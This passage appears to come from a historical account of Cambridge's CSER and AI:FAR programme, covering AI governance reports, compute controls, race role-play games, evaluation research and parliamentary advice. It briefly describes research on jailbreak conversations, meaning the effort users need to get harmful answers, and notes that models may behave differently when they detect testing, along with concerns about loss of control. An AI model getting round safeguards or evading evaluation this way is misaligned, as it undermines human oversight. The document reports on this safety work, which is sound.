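Precise measurement of computing power is a *hardware* mechanism. Training advanced AI systems takes large amounts of computing power, and in 2020 developers had no standard way to report how much they used. With good measurements, an auditor might notice that a company had much more computing power than it had reported using on a project, and ask what the rest was for.

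The industry and governments have since adopted several of these ideas, at least in part. Red teaming is now common at the leading AI companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI give outside evaluators access to some of their internal work. California requires large developers to report serious safety incidents. Nvidia has built secure enclaves, which protect data and software from the rest of the computer, into some of its AI chips. The US government has begun to provide computing power for academic AI researchers. But outside evaluation still depends largely on agreements with the companies being evaluated, so it is weaker than the independent auditing originally proposed.

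It is difficult to say how much of this was due to the report. It took many of its ideas from cybersecurity and aviation, others were making similar proposals, and some of the people who wrote it worked at companies that later adopted them. CSER's main contribution was to help organise the workshop and lead the writing of the report.

The paper also acknowledged the limits of its approach. It is easier to verify a narrow claim, such as a score on one safety test, than the broad claim that a system is safe. People may not bother to check a claim even when they can. And if they show that a company has said something false, they may have no power to make it change course.

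### Near-term and long-term concerns

Both reports dealt mostly with existing AI or systems that might appear soon, although CSER was founded to study risks to humanity's whole future. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave of CFI defended this kind of work in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). People who discuss the effects of AI often divide into near-term and long-term camps. In the abstract, which CSER reprinted for its board, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh called this divide "a mistake" and asked for more attention to how the two perspectives connect.

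CSER's two big AI reports suggest what those connections might be. The conclusion of the 2018 report looks beyond its five-year limit to highly capable systems that anyone could direct towards a new and dangerous goal. The habits of caution it recommends for existing AI would matter even more for such systems. Similarly, an auditor who learns to check claims about bias or privacy today may be better prepared to check claims about a much more dangerous system later. It would be risky to wait until these institutions were essential before starting to build them.

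One objection to bridging the two sets of concerns is that it blurs priorities. Almost any current problem with AI has some connection to the long term, so a small centre cannot decide what to work on just by looking for a connection. The 2020 report is open to this criticism. Brundage and colleagues dealt with safety, security, fairness and privacy together, and said they were uncertain which claims about AI were most important to verify. A donor who cared mainly about human extinction might reasonably ask why CSER's staff were helping to promote rewards for finding biased algorithms.

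Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh could correctly reply that connected problems need not be equally important, but CSER would still need a way to choose between them. A reasonable test is whether work on a present problem produces a method or an institution that people will need for the larger one. Independent auditing and the measurement of computing power pass this test easily. The case for protecting users' personal data is weaker, though the same techniques might sometimes let an auditor examine a sensitive system securely. The bridging argument therefore supports much of CSER's work on AI governance, but not everything that could be called AI governance.

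CSER later hired for this combination of interests. In spring 2019 Jess Whittlestone, already a postdoctoral researcher at CFI, joined a project on AI foresight, policy and ethics. She had just led a report on the many sets of ethical principles for AI. She and her colleagues recommended studying the conflicts that arise in putting these principles into practice. AI:FAR later continued this research.

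### Support for technical safety

CSER did little technical AI safety research of its own in this period, but it helped others do it. In January 2019 Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues led SafeAI, a workshop at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. It featured more than 20 papers on AI safety. Academic careers depend on publications, so the workshop gave researchers a practical reason to work on safety as well as an audience. CSER said the event had encouraged leading AI researchers to publish on the subject. Some of them would probably have written their papers anyway, and CSER did not estimate how many papers the workshop had prompted.

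The centre also supported Engineering Safe AI, a reading group run by Cambridge students. CSER said in 2018 that the group aimed to introduce master's and doctoral students to AI safety research so that they would consider a career in it. The group cost little and could have had a large effect if even one or two members became safety researchers, but CSER did not report what the members went on to do.

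This made good use of CSER's ability to bring people together and did not require a large grant for AI. But organising workshops and reading groups did not give the centre many people who could build or test AI systems. Its AI publications in early 2019 included the article by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh and a survey by Avin of ways to explore possible AI futures, neither of which was technical safety research. John Burden, a computer scientist, joined in 2020 and partly filled this gap.

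## AI: Futures and Responsibility, the programme shared with CFI

Since about 2020, CSER has done most of its AI research through AI:FAR, which it shares with CFI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh took charge of the programme when he stepped down from the main role running CSER. According to Cambridge's Trust & Technology Initiative, the programme studies which developments in AI could have extreme or long-lasting effects on society. It also recommends ways to shape those effects and works with governments, companies and civil society to put the recommendations into practice.

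In 2020 its researchers were writing about AI in the Covid-19 pandemic and studying what people thought of software that tries to recognise emotions. AI:FAR's *Research themes* describes the programme as "now heavily focused" on powerful general-purpose AI, systems that can do many kinds of task, such as the models behind ChatGPT.

### Staff, money and credit

AI:FAR does not seem to employ anyone directly. Its researchers hold posts at CSER or CFI, both part of the University of Cambridge. For example, the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Academic staff* page lists Ó hÉigeartaigh under CFI, and its *Shahar Avin* page lists Avin at CSER.

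Several people have held posts at both centres. The table draws on CFI's page *AI: Futures and responsibility*, the member list *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)* from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, and other notices from CSER and CFI. Most of these pages are undated, so some of the posts may have ended.

| Researcher | At CSER | At CFI |
|---|---|---|
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | former executive director, later a research affiliate | associate director for research strategy; director of AI:FAR |
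| Shahar Avin | assistant research professor | not listed |
| Jess Whittlestone | worked on CSER projects | senior research fellow, 2018–2021 |
| Haydn Belfield | academic project manager | research fellow |
| Matthijs Maas | researcher in 2022 | associate fellow |
| John Burden | senior research associate | senior research fellow; a programme co-director |

CSER's *Primer on recent CSER research by Matthijs Maas* (2022) mentions Maas's post at the centre. Whittlestone left CFI in 2021 and later worked at a policy institute.

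The programme's funding includes CFI's ten-year grant from the Leverhulme Trust and other funders' support for particular people. The Future of Life Institute gave Belfield a grant to study an international AI agency and a "CERN for AI", a shared laboratory that would centralise and monitor the development of very advanced systems. CSER co-founder Jaan Tallinn gave $16,000 in 2024 to top up a scholarship for Belfield.

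Tallinn has also supported the programme itself. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that he give AI:FAR $280,000 for general support, with the university receiving the money. If a researcher costs £50,000 a year, this would pay for about four for a year. AI:FAR does not appear among the fund's recommendations for 2025 or 2026, although it may not have applied. CFI's ten-year Leverhulme grant was also nearing its end, which would be October 2026 if counted from the centre's launch.

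Both centres take credit for the work. In November 2021 CSER announced a paper by Shin-Shin Hua and Belfield on whether safety agreements between rival AI companies might break competition law. AI:FAR also lists it under *Academic papers*. CFI published Whittlestone, Belfield and colleagues' *Comment on the EU's world-first AI regulation* (2021), although Avin was one of its seven authors. For the 2021 REF, the national assessment of university research, Cambridge described CFI's influence separately from CSER's.

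Adding CSER's AI papers to CFI's would therefore count some of them twice. CSER's share of the university's AI research on these subjects also depends partly on what is counted. It is much higher if it includes everything from AI:FAR than if it includes only papers by people with a post at CSER.

### Helping honest companies prove it

AI:FAR continued the research on trust that Avin, Belfield and Miles Brundage had begun in 2019. Their 2020 report proposed ten ways for AI developers to support their claims with evidence. In 2021 the three and other colleagues published *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, a three-page policy argument in *Science* that presented some of the same ideas to a wider scientific audience.

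The "gap" is the one the 2020 report described between a company's ethical principles and what outsiders can check. Avin and colleagues wanted developers to be able to earn trust if they deserve it. The condition matters because a measure is useful only if a careless company would find it difficult to meet. Publishing a list of values, for example, makes every company look responsible, so it does not help people choose between them.

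The article's measures mostly come from the 2020 report: red teaming, audit trails, independent audits, rewards for people who find flaws, and shared reports of incidents. Every developer benefits if all of them report their failures, but a company that reports alone may lose customers or face a lawsuit. A trusted third party could reduce that risk by collecting the reports and removing the names. A law requiring every developer to report would do more, because the least careful companies have the most to hide and are the least likely to volunteer.

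The programme later returned to this problem in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), by Homewood, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, including Ó hÉigeartaigh. The paper examines independent checks on whether AI companies follow their own safety policies. Such a review can reassure the public and a company's own board, but it costs money and gives outsiders access to sensitive information. A company with a weak policy could also pass easily, so someone still needs to judge the policy itself.

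### Why govern chips?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, is probably the programme's best-known work on AI policy. Its 19 authors included Avin and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. CSER and CFI shared credit for it with Cambridge's Bennett Institute for Public Policy, OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

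Developers need data, algorithms and computing power to make an advanced AI system. Sastry and colleagues argued that computing power is the easiest of these for governments to influence, for four reasons:

- **It is detectable.** Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in large data centres that use a great deal of electricity.
- **It is excludable.** A government can stop someone from getting a chip, whereas people can copy data and algorithms almost for free.
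- **It is quantifiable.** Officials can count chips and estimate how many calculations they can do.
- **Its supply chain is concentrated.** Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print the most advanced ones.

Large training runs are hard to hide because they need so many chips for so long. As a rough estimate, if a chip can do 10^15 operations a second and training uses 40% of this capacity, a run of 10^26 operations would keep about 29,000 chips busy for 100 days. In 2023 the US government required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. It later withdrew the rule, but California's law on advanced AI uses the same figure.

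The paper described three ways to use this control. Governments could gain *visibility*, for example by keeping a register of advanced chips and requiring reports of large training runs. They could change the *allocation* of computing power by giving more to academics or to projects with clear public benefits. And they could use this control for *enforcement*, for instance with hardware that limits how many chips someone can connect or requires several parties to agree before a risky training run begins.

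These ideas differ greatly in how practical they are. A government can ask for reports on large training runs now, but limits built into chips would need new engineering and would have to resist tampering. Export controls already restrict who can buy advanced chips, although smugglers can evade them.

Sastry and colleagues admitted that controls on computing power could do harm. Monitoring might expose private data or commercial secrets. A government that decides who may use the most powerful computers could abuse that authority, and badly designed rules could slow useful research. They therefore recommended leaving small users alone, protecting privacy, reviewing the rules regularly and giving people ways to challenge decisions.

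They also acknowledged that the method may become less effective. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability, and better chips make that power cheaper. A model that once needed a huge data centre may eventually become available to many more people. Some dangerous systems, such as specialised models for biology, may never need much computing power. Developers might also divide training among several sites.

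Controls on chips are thus better suited to monitoring the few developers at the frontier than to keeping an existing ability from everyone else. Monitoring those developers is still valuable because they are likely to build the first systems with a new dangerous ability. However, a fixed threshold needs frequent revision, and governments must combine it with tests of what a model can do.

### Acting out an AI race

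Before adopting such policies, governments would benefit from knowing how rival companies and states might respond. Avin has used role-play to study this. His methods also include workshops and agent-based models, which are computer simulations of many interacting individuals, according to the University of Cambridge page *Shahar Avin*.

In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2020), Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox described a game they had developed over two years and tested at more than 30 events, with three to 70 participants. The game is meant both to explore what might happen and to train people who develop or regulate AI. Players from AI laboratories can practise decisions they may later face at work, without the real consequences.

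The game became *Intelligence Rising*. Teams play governments and leading AI companies. In each round they decide what to research and which policies to pursue, and they can negotiate with other teams. A facilitator determines the consequences, partly by chance. For example, a company team might have to choose between testing a new system for longer and releasing it before a competitor.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Gruetzemacher, Avin, Fox and Saeri, draws on 43 simulation games played over four years. The facilitators found that races between teams were often destabilising and that the teams needed international cooperation to avoid catastrophe. Players reached agreements but struggled to make them robust. Cybersecurity was another common theme, because a leading team loses much of its advantage if a rival can steal its work. Unexpected crises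 sometimes changed the course of a game completely.

These findings are useful as warnings but are weak evidence about how likely any future is. The designers decided which technologies teams could develop and how dangerous they would be, so a race between teams may partly reflect the rules. The players were not a random sample of political leaders, and they knew that no lives were at stake. The paper relied on the facilitators' experience of the games rather than a controlled experiment. Comparing many games that differ in a single rule, such as whether teams can verify an agreement, would test the conclusions better.

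Donors have nevertheless funded the method, which was developed at CSER. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $49,256 in 2024 and $523,000 in 2026 for Technology Strategy Roleplay, a charity outside the university that runs *Intelligence Rising*. The 2026 sum is almost twice what the fund recommended for AI:FAR in 2024.

### What can an AI system do?

The programme's main technical subject has become evaluation, which means testing what AI systems can do and how they behave. Some of this work began as a way to give governments better information. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Whittlestone and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that governments should build their own capacity to measure AI systems and their effects, so that they would not have to rely on developers for this information.

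In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Cremer and Whittlestone looked for warning signs further ahead. They proposed asking experts which advances would have to come before a major change in AI, then diagramming how these advances depend on one another. An advance on which many others depend is a "canary", named after the birds that warned miners of bad air. Governments can use the method to decide what to watch for, but not to predict when the change will come. It works only if the experts can foresee the route that progress will take.

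Avin and Whittlestone also contributed to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Shevlane, Farquhar, Garfinkel and colleagues. The paper distinguished between what a model can do and what it tends to do. A model might be able to carry out a cyberattack but reliably refuse. Developers need to test for both, since a dangerous ability matters more if the model will use it against its users' wishes or if a criminal can easily get it to help.

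Burden's work deals more with how to evaluate AI systems. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (2023), by Burnell, Schellaert, Burden and colleagues, criticised the habit of reporting a single average score. A medical system might be right for 95% of patients overall but for only 60% of those with a rare condition, and a doctor who saw only the average would not know this. The paper recommended that researchers break down their results by type of case and publish the result for every test item, so that others can look for patterns the developers missed.

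In *Conversational complexity for assessing risk in large language models* (2025), Burden, Cebrian and Hernández-Orallo asked how much effort a user needs to get a harmful answer. One measure is the number of turns in the conversation. Another is its *complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that would produce everything the user typed. Nobody can calculate this length exactly in general, so they estimated it by using a language model to measure how predictable the user's words were. If the model gives a message a probability of *p*, the message contains −log₂ *p* bits of information, so a probability of 1 in 1,024 counts as 10 bits.

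They applied these measures to a large collection of conversations in which people had tried to make models misbehave. A harmful answer that follows a short, ordinary request is more worrying than one that takes a long and unusual conversation, because many more people could get it, even by accident. However, complexity measures how hard a trick is to describe, and even a complicated trick can be easy to use once someone has posted it online for others to paste in.

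A larger project tried to predict how models would perform on new tasks. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2025), by Zhou, Pacchiardi, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, introduced 18 scales for rating what a question demands, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge it needs. A language model used the scales to rate questions from 63 tasks. The researchers then compared these ratings with the answers of 15 language models and worked out an ability profile for each model. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the difficulty level at which it succeeds half the time.

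Zhou and colleagues used the profiles to predict whether a model would answer a particular question correctly, and did so more accurately than strong alternative methods, especially for unfamiliar tasks. They also found that popular tests often measure something other than what their names suggest. For example, a test of reasoning may also require a lot of knowledge. The scales are therefore an advance over average scores, but they do not by themselves show whether a model would behave differently if it detected that it was being tested.

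The philosopher Alexandru Marcoci brought the evaluation of AI agents to CSER. Agents are systems that carry out a task in many steps, for example by writing and running code. On 19 April 2024 CSER announced that he had won funding from Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, through its programme on benchmarking language-model agents on "consequential real-world tasks". Most tests at the time measured how well models answered set questions, which gave little indication of whether they could do a whole job.

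Marcoci helped to study one such job, checking published research. In *Comparing human-only, AI-assisted, and AI-led teams* (2025), Brodeur, Valenta, Marcoci and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce the results of social science papers. Some teams worked without AI, some used it as an assistant, and some let it do the work with as little guidance as possible.

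The human-only teams succeeded about as often as those with an AI assistant, and AI assistance did not help people find major errors either. Compared with the AI-led teams, the human-only teams had a success rate 57 percentage points higher and found on average 1.1 more major errors per team. The random assignment makes this good evidence about the AI systems that the teams used, but those systems are now well out of date. Researchers can repeat the experiment with better agents.

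### Working with China

If an AI race is as unstable as Avin's games suggest, cooperation between the United States, China and other countries is important. Ó hÉigeartaigh was interested in such cooperation before AI:FAR began. In 2018, he and Stephen Cave argued that even talk of a "race" could be dangerous, because it encourages developers to neglect safety and governments to see one another as enemies.

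He developed a more practical argument with Whittlestone, Yang Liu and the Chinese researchers Yi Zeng and Zhe Liu in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020). They thought people usually underestimated how much of the problem came from misunderstandings between East Asia and the West rather than from deep disagreements about values. Countries that disagree about values can still agree on a practical rule. Two governments might have very different views on privacy but both want to prevent accidents with AI in weapons.

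Their recommendations were modest and cheap: translate important documents, publish in more than one language, exchange researchers and work together on shared questions. These steps could correct factual mistakes and give researchers contacts to call on in a crisis. They would do much less about conflicting interests, because a government may understand its rival well and still want the stronger AI.

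Ó hÉigeartaigh has continued to work with Zeng. AI:FAR lists two reports they wrote in 2025 for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation with close links to the Chinese government. One was about AI and sustainable development, and the other was about a global framework for AI safety and governance.

He has also co-chaired the International AI Governance Programme of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to SCAI's *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh* (2025), a biography for a conference in Singapore. The biography's heading wrongly calls him director of CSER, but the text gives his correct post at AI:FAR. The role lets him introduce foreign safety researchers to influential people in China, but there is a risk that the hosts will use well-known foreign academics to make their policies look more widely accepted than they are.

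The conference in Singapore led to a more concrete agreement. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) with Bengio, Maharaj, Ong and many others, including leading researchers from China and the United States. It set priorities for research on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after their release, but did not commit any government to act. Rivals can cooperate on some of this work because a method for preventing accidents helps everyone, although some safety research also makes AI more capable.

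This work is in some tension with the programme's research on chips. The concentrated supply chain that makes computing power governable also lets the United States restrict China's access to it, and Chinese researchers may reasonably be wary of colleagues who recommend such controls. But a future agreement to limit dangerous AI would need a way to check that both sides were keeping to it, and counting chips is one of the few practical options. AI:FAR is well placed to study both problems together.

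### The programme in 2025 and 2026

The programme's work has shifted towards evaluating AI. Three of the 14 works from 2021 on AI:FAR's list were mainly about measuring or testing AI, compared with eight of the 17 from 2025. In one of the newest works, Burden and colleagues used a test from psychology on AI models that can process images. People notice a red dot among blue ones almost immediately but take longer to find an object defined by two features, and the researchers looked for similar patterns in the models.

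Two of the 2025 studies appeared in a European Union collection of research for the AI Act, the EU's law regulating AI. One proposed a way to classify general-purpose models. The other proposed that regulators decide whether a company's modified model counts as a new one by how far its behaviour has changed. Without such a test, a developer could avoid new obligations by calling a much more capable model an update.

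Lorenzo Pacchiardi and José Hernández-Orallo, who worked on both studies, now sit with Ó hÉigeartaigh on the 60-member AI Act Scientific Panel. The European Commission announced the panel's appointment on 1 June 2026, according to ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers. The panel advises the Commission's AI Office and national authorities, and can alert the office to "systemic risks". In this law, the phrase means large-scale dangers from the most capable models, which differs from CSER's usual meaning.

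The panel's members nominated Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair, according to the European Commission. On 9 October 2026 they held a special meeting about incidents in which people had lost control of AI models, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI that improves itself. The second regular meeting followed on 23 November. Members serve for 24 months in a personal capacity, so AI:FAR has no official role. But the nomination probably gives the programme's leader more direct access to regulators than any of its papers has.

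Cambridge credited these appointments to CFI. The university's School of Arts and Humanities called all three men CFI staff in a notice, and the Institute for Technology and Humanity described them as CFI academics in July 2026. Neither notice mentions CSER or AI:FAR.

The programme also seems to have lost two of its central researchers, Belfield and Burden. Neither was on the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* page in May 2026, although CFI's undated programme page lists both. The staff list may be incomplete, but the absence of both suggests that they had left. Burden would be especially hard to replace, since he was an author of at least eight of the 17 works from 2025.

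AI:FAR still described itself as a collaboration between CFI and CSER in November 2025, and the two centres have not announced a separation. In practice it has moved closer to CFI, where Ó hÉigeartaigh, Pacchiardi and Hernández-Orallo work. Avin was still at CSER in May 2026 but is not a listed author on any of the 2025 works. Other CSER staff still contribute. Maurice Chiodo and Kennedy Mbeva, both listed as research associates at CSER, helped to write a 2025 paper on how governments' solutions to one crisis might create a bigger one.

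## Advising the UK Parliament and government

CSER's researchers have advised British politicians and officials on AI, and on catastrophic risk more generally, since at least 2017. There is plenty of evidence that decision-makers heard this advice, and some that it appeared in official documents, such as a committee's recommendations or a government strategy. There is very little evidence that it led the government to do anything it would not otherwise have done.

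### A parliamentary group for future generations

An all-party parliamentary group is a group of MPs and members of the House of Lords who meet to discuss a particular subject. Parliament recognises these groups but gives them no powers or money, so charities or companies often pay for the staff of the more active ones.

Cambridge students set up the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations in October 2017, with CSER researchers as their mentors. The idea came from a student research project on how other countries' political systems represent people not yet born. The group launched in Parliament on 22 January 2018. CSER reported that the group had 18 members, including Martin Rees and the chair, Labour MP Daniel Zeichner. In *New APPG launched to fight for Future Generations*, Hanton (2018) reported that Rees's opening speech criticised short-term policymaking and warned of risks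 from biology, cyberattacks and AI. The students ran the group from CSER, according to FDSD's *All parties for tomorrow* (2018).

One of the first meetings of the APPG for Future Generations was about how to make AI safe for humans. Rees chaired it, and the speakers were CSER's Shahar Avin, Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson and Edward Felten, a former White House technology official. The group's *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks* dates the meeting to July 2017, before the group existed, but CSER listed it among its events for mid-2018. Other meetings covered the resilience of infrastructure and Britain's readiness for a pandemic. (CSER's spring 2019 report dates the pandemic meeting to November 2019, evidently a mistake for 2018.) The meetings gave CSER access to parliamentarians, but CSER did not claim that they had changed any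 policy.

The group grew much faster once it had paid staff. It had 23 members in March 2019, when it hired two coordinators, Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon. By June 2021 it had 108, about one in 13 of all MPs and peers (Brian and Hilton, *Impact report*, 2021). It cost about £63,500 to run for the 13 months to June 2021, and most of the money came from donors concerned with existential risk. By June 2022 the group had received over $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum. CSER itself received $312,000 through the fund between 2019 and 2021.

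The staff spent about a quarter of their time campaigning for a Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill, which CSER said was based on its research. The bill would create a commissioner to protect the interests of future generations and require the government to assess how new policies would affect them. In March 2020 the government said it could not support the bill as it stood. Lord Bird, the group's co-chair, introduced a new version in the House of Lords in May 2021, but bills from individual members rarely become law.

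The campaign had more success in Scotland. The group helped Philippa Whitford, a Scottish National Party MP, draft a resolution, which her party's conference passed in November 2020. The party's next manifesto promised a law requiring public bodies to consider the long-term consequences of their decisions. The party had clearly adopted the idea, though a manifesto promise has no effect until a government acts on it.

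A paper on how Britain manages risk took only an eighth of the staff's time and probably achieved more. Hilton and Baylon wrote it as research affiliates of CSER, with separate funding from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In November 2020 Cabinet Office staff told them by email that the government would review the method behind its national risk assessment. The Integrated Review, a major statement of security and foreign policy published in March 2021, committed the government to reviewing its approach. The deputy national security adviser then wrote to thank Hilton, saying his work had contributed to the statement.

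That letter is some of the best outside evidence that anyone connected with CSER influenced government policy, although it is known only from Hilton's account. Brian and Hilton gave the group 85% of the credit for the review and thought there was a 67% chance that it would not have happened otherwise. They had lowered that estimate from over 90% because officials had agreed so easily that they might already have been planning something similar. Even 67% seems generous, because COVID-19 had just exposed serious weaknesses in Britain's planning and the government had strong reasons to review it without being asked.

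The *Impact report* was also written partly for donors, so its claims need some care. Brian and Hilton said in one place that more than 32 parliamentarians attended the launch of the risk paper, but their detailed list gives 23 MPs and peers and nine officials or staff. They also claimed about one major policy success for every £35,000 spent, but they counted a manifesto promise and a commitment to hold a review before either had produced a new law or a better risk assessment.

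The group later became less closely tied to CSER. The APPG for Future Generations' *About the Secretariat* says that the Centre for Policy Foresight, a think tank Hilton co-directs, provides the group's staff. The think tank still worked closely with CSER, where Hilton remained a research affiliate.

### Meetings with officials

In 2018 Avin presented the Malicious Use report to the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the work of government. By spring 2019 CSER's researchers had also advised the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then the government's advisory body on AI. CSER said such work stopped research papers from going unused. It did not say what its researchers had recommended or what the advisory body did with the advice.

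Other meetings took place through Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), whose fellowship programme introduces senior civil servants to researchers. CSaP lists 19 people from CSER in its network. Only a few have worked mainly on AI, while others study disease, food supplies, volcanoes or the collapse of past societies. An official who came to ask about one of these risks could easily meet someone who worked on another, which is an advantage of a broad centre, though one that is hard to measure.

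Some of the contacts led to joint work. CSER and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, ran a series of workshops on how advances in machine learning could change propaganda. Avin also contributed to an ethics framework for AI start-ups produced by Digital Catapult, a government-funded innovation centre. The aim was to influence companies while they were young enough to change easily. The framework is a published result of CSER's advice, but CSER did not say which parts came from Avin or how many start-ups used it.

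Private advice is rarely recorded, so the written evidence may understate CSER's influence. In a Lords debate in July 2023, Lord Fairfax of Cameron thanked "a brilliant young AI researcher at Cambridge" who was studying the risks and impacts of AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023). He did not name the researcher, who could have worked at CSER, CFI or elsewhere in the university.

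### The Lords inquiry on AI

Parliamentary inquiries are easier to study because the committees publish both the evidence they receive and their conclusions. In June 2017 the House of Lords appointed a committee to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of AI. CSER's Simon Beard sent it written evidence that October, with help from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Avin, Haydn Belfield and two researchers from outside CSER.

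In *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, Beard (2017) argued that the committee should care about who benefits from AI as well as how large the benefits are. Beard also argued that future advances could pose a catastrophic risk, and that government intervention might reduce this risk but could also make it worse.

The House of Lords committee published *AI in the UK* (2018) the following April. The report's main proposal was a code of ethics for AI across all industries. One of the code's five principles was that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" people, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Can we build AI that doesn't turn on us?* (2018). The committee also asked the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, to clarify who would be liable when an AI system caused harm. It warned against letting a few large technology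 companies monopolise AI but saw no need for a special AI regulator, according to Bird & Bird's *Artificial Intelligence in the UK*.

The warning about monopolies fits Beard's concern with who benefits from AI. The principle about destructive power partly overlaps with the section on catastrophic risk, although it would apply equally to a small autonomous weapon. However, the committee presented AI mainly as an economic opportunity for Britain, and its chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, said the country could lead the world in developing AI ethically, according to UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018). The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* urged the committee to keep a more open mind about the long-term impact of AI and suggested that its members talk to Rees.

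None of the overlap can be confidently credited to CSER. The committee drew on evidence from 280 witnesses, according to the law firm Covington, and many of them probably worried about monopolies and autonomous weapons. CFI also sent its own evidence, written mainly by Stephen Cave with help from staff at both centres. Even if the committee took an idea from Cambridge, it would be difficult to say which centre supplied it.

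### The Lords inquiry on extreme risks

CSER had much better access to the Lords committee on risk assessment and risk planning, which began work in October 2020. Its members included Rees and Des Browne, a former defence secretary who had become a CSER research affiliate. Catherine Rhodes, then CSER's executive director, gave evidence in person on biosecurity, and Beard did so on technology. CSER also sent the committee written evidence and a separate summary of methods for studying the future.

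Rees seems to have had a large part in the inquiry. When the Lords debated the committee's report in January 2023, a minister said that Rees had "fathered—or perhaps grandfathered" it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023). Brian and Hilton credited the parliamentary group, to which Rees belonged, with creating a new select committee, presumably this one.

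Avin, Sundaram and colleagues, in *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, used "extreme risk" to mean global catastrophic and existential risks. They noted that some researchers set the threshold for a global catastrophe at the loss of 10% of humanity, and others at 10 million deaths. They then offered a way to analyse such risks, which asks three questions about any possible disaster:

- Which system that people need for survival would it damage?
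- How would the damage spread around the world?
- Why might people fail to prevent or contain it?

In a pandemic, for example, the disease damages the human body, spreads through travel and contact, and becomes a catastrophe if governments fail to identify and contain it in time. This approach is useful because very different disasters can share a weakness. A government that makes its food supply more resilient is better prepared for a volcanic eruption, a war or a crop disease, without having to predict which will come first.

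The House of Lords committee published its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, in December 2021. Its definition of extreme risk was much wider than CSER's and included events that affect only one country or region. One of the report's case studies was a damaged dam in Derbyshire that forced about 1,500 people to leave their homes. CSER had asked the committee to pay special attention to far larger disasters.

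The table compares some of the main proposals.

| Subject | CSER's written evidence | The committee's report |
|---|---|---|
| Connected risks | Study how hazards interact, and reduce the weaknesses they share | Prepare for failures that spread, and build general resilience |
| Foresight | Carry out regular and transparent horizon scans within and across risk areas | Make more use of systems thinking and methods for studying the future |
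| International action | Pursue agreements on global risks, including limits on military AI | Say which agreements Britain wants, and help to set up global disease surveillance |
| National institutions | No new body proposed | Create an Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a Government Chief Risk Officer |

The committee's proposals on connected risks and foresight are very similar to CSER's. The committee also cited CSER's evidence on foresight and quoted its argument that countries need to tackle global risks together. This confirms that the committee used CSER's work, but the confirmation is not fully independent because two committee members had links to the centre. The committee received 99 written submissions and questioned 85 witnesses, several of whom made points similar to CSER's. The committee's most ambitious proposal, the new office, was not in CSER's written evidence.

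Beard's oral evidence was more cautious than CSER's written recommendation. Beard warned the committee not to be misled by the "hype" around foresight, and said that good foresight work should be transparent, open to challenge and carried out by a diverse group. The committee reported this advice alongside praise from other witnesses. The advice is useful because a government can easily commission a study of the future and then ignore any conclusion it dislikes.

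CSER's points about AI fared less well. Three of the five people who prepared the written evidence (Avin, Jess Whittlestone and Matthijs Maas) worked mainly on AI. Avin and colleagues wanted Britain to take an early lead in seeking international limits on military AI, especially where it might affect nuclear weapons. They also argued that there was limited time to set international norms for AI. The committee noted that Beard, Cave and two other witnesses had supported international work on AI risks, but the specific international measures it recommended were disease surveillance and the sharing of data on new infections.

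This was a reasonable priority during a pandemic, but it also shows a drawback of presenting AI as one of many risks. CSER's breadth helped bring its AI researchers into a major inquiry, but their proposals had to compete with those on pandemics, climate change and ageing dams.

In March 2022, the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* welcomed the committee's recommendations and agreed with the "spirit" of the report, but this committed the government to very little. Rees was not satisfied, and told the Lords in January 2023 that people were "still in denial about a whole raft of newly emergent mega-threats", according to Parallel Parliament.

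CSER also advised the Cabinet Office directly on its planned National Resilience Strategy. It responded to the consultation in September 2021 with *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (Maas, Cooke and colleagues, 2021), whose eight authors included specialists in AI, biology and communication. Brian and Hilton reported that Penny Mordaunt, the minister who launched the consultation that year, mentioned the work of CSER and the Future of Humanity Institute in her speech. But they remained sceptical that the parliamentary group had influenced the consultation, even though it echoed many of the group's ideas.

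### Comparison with the EU and the UN

In 2019, CSER sent written advice to the European Union's expert group on AI and the United Nations panel on digital cooperation, both of which accepted advice from anyone. CSER's co-founder Jaan Tallinn sat on the EU group, much as Rees later sat on the Lords committee, but none of its founders sat on the UN panel.

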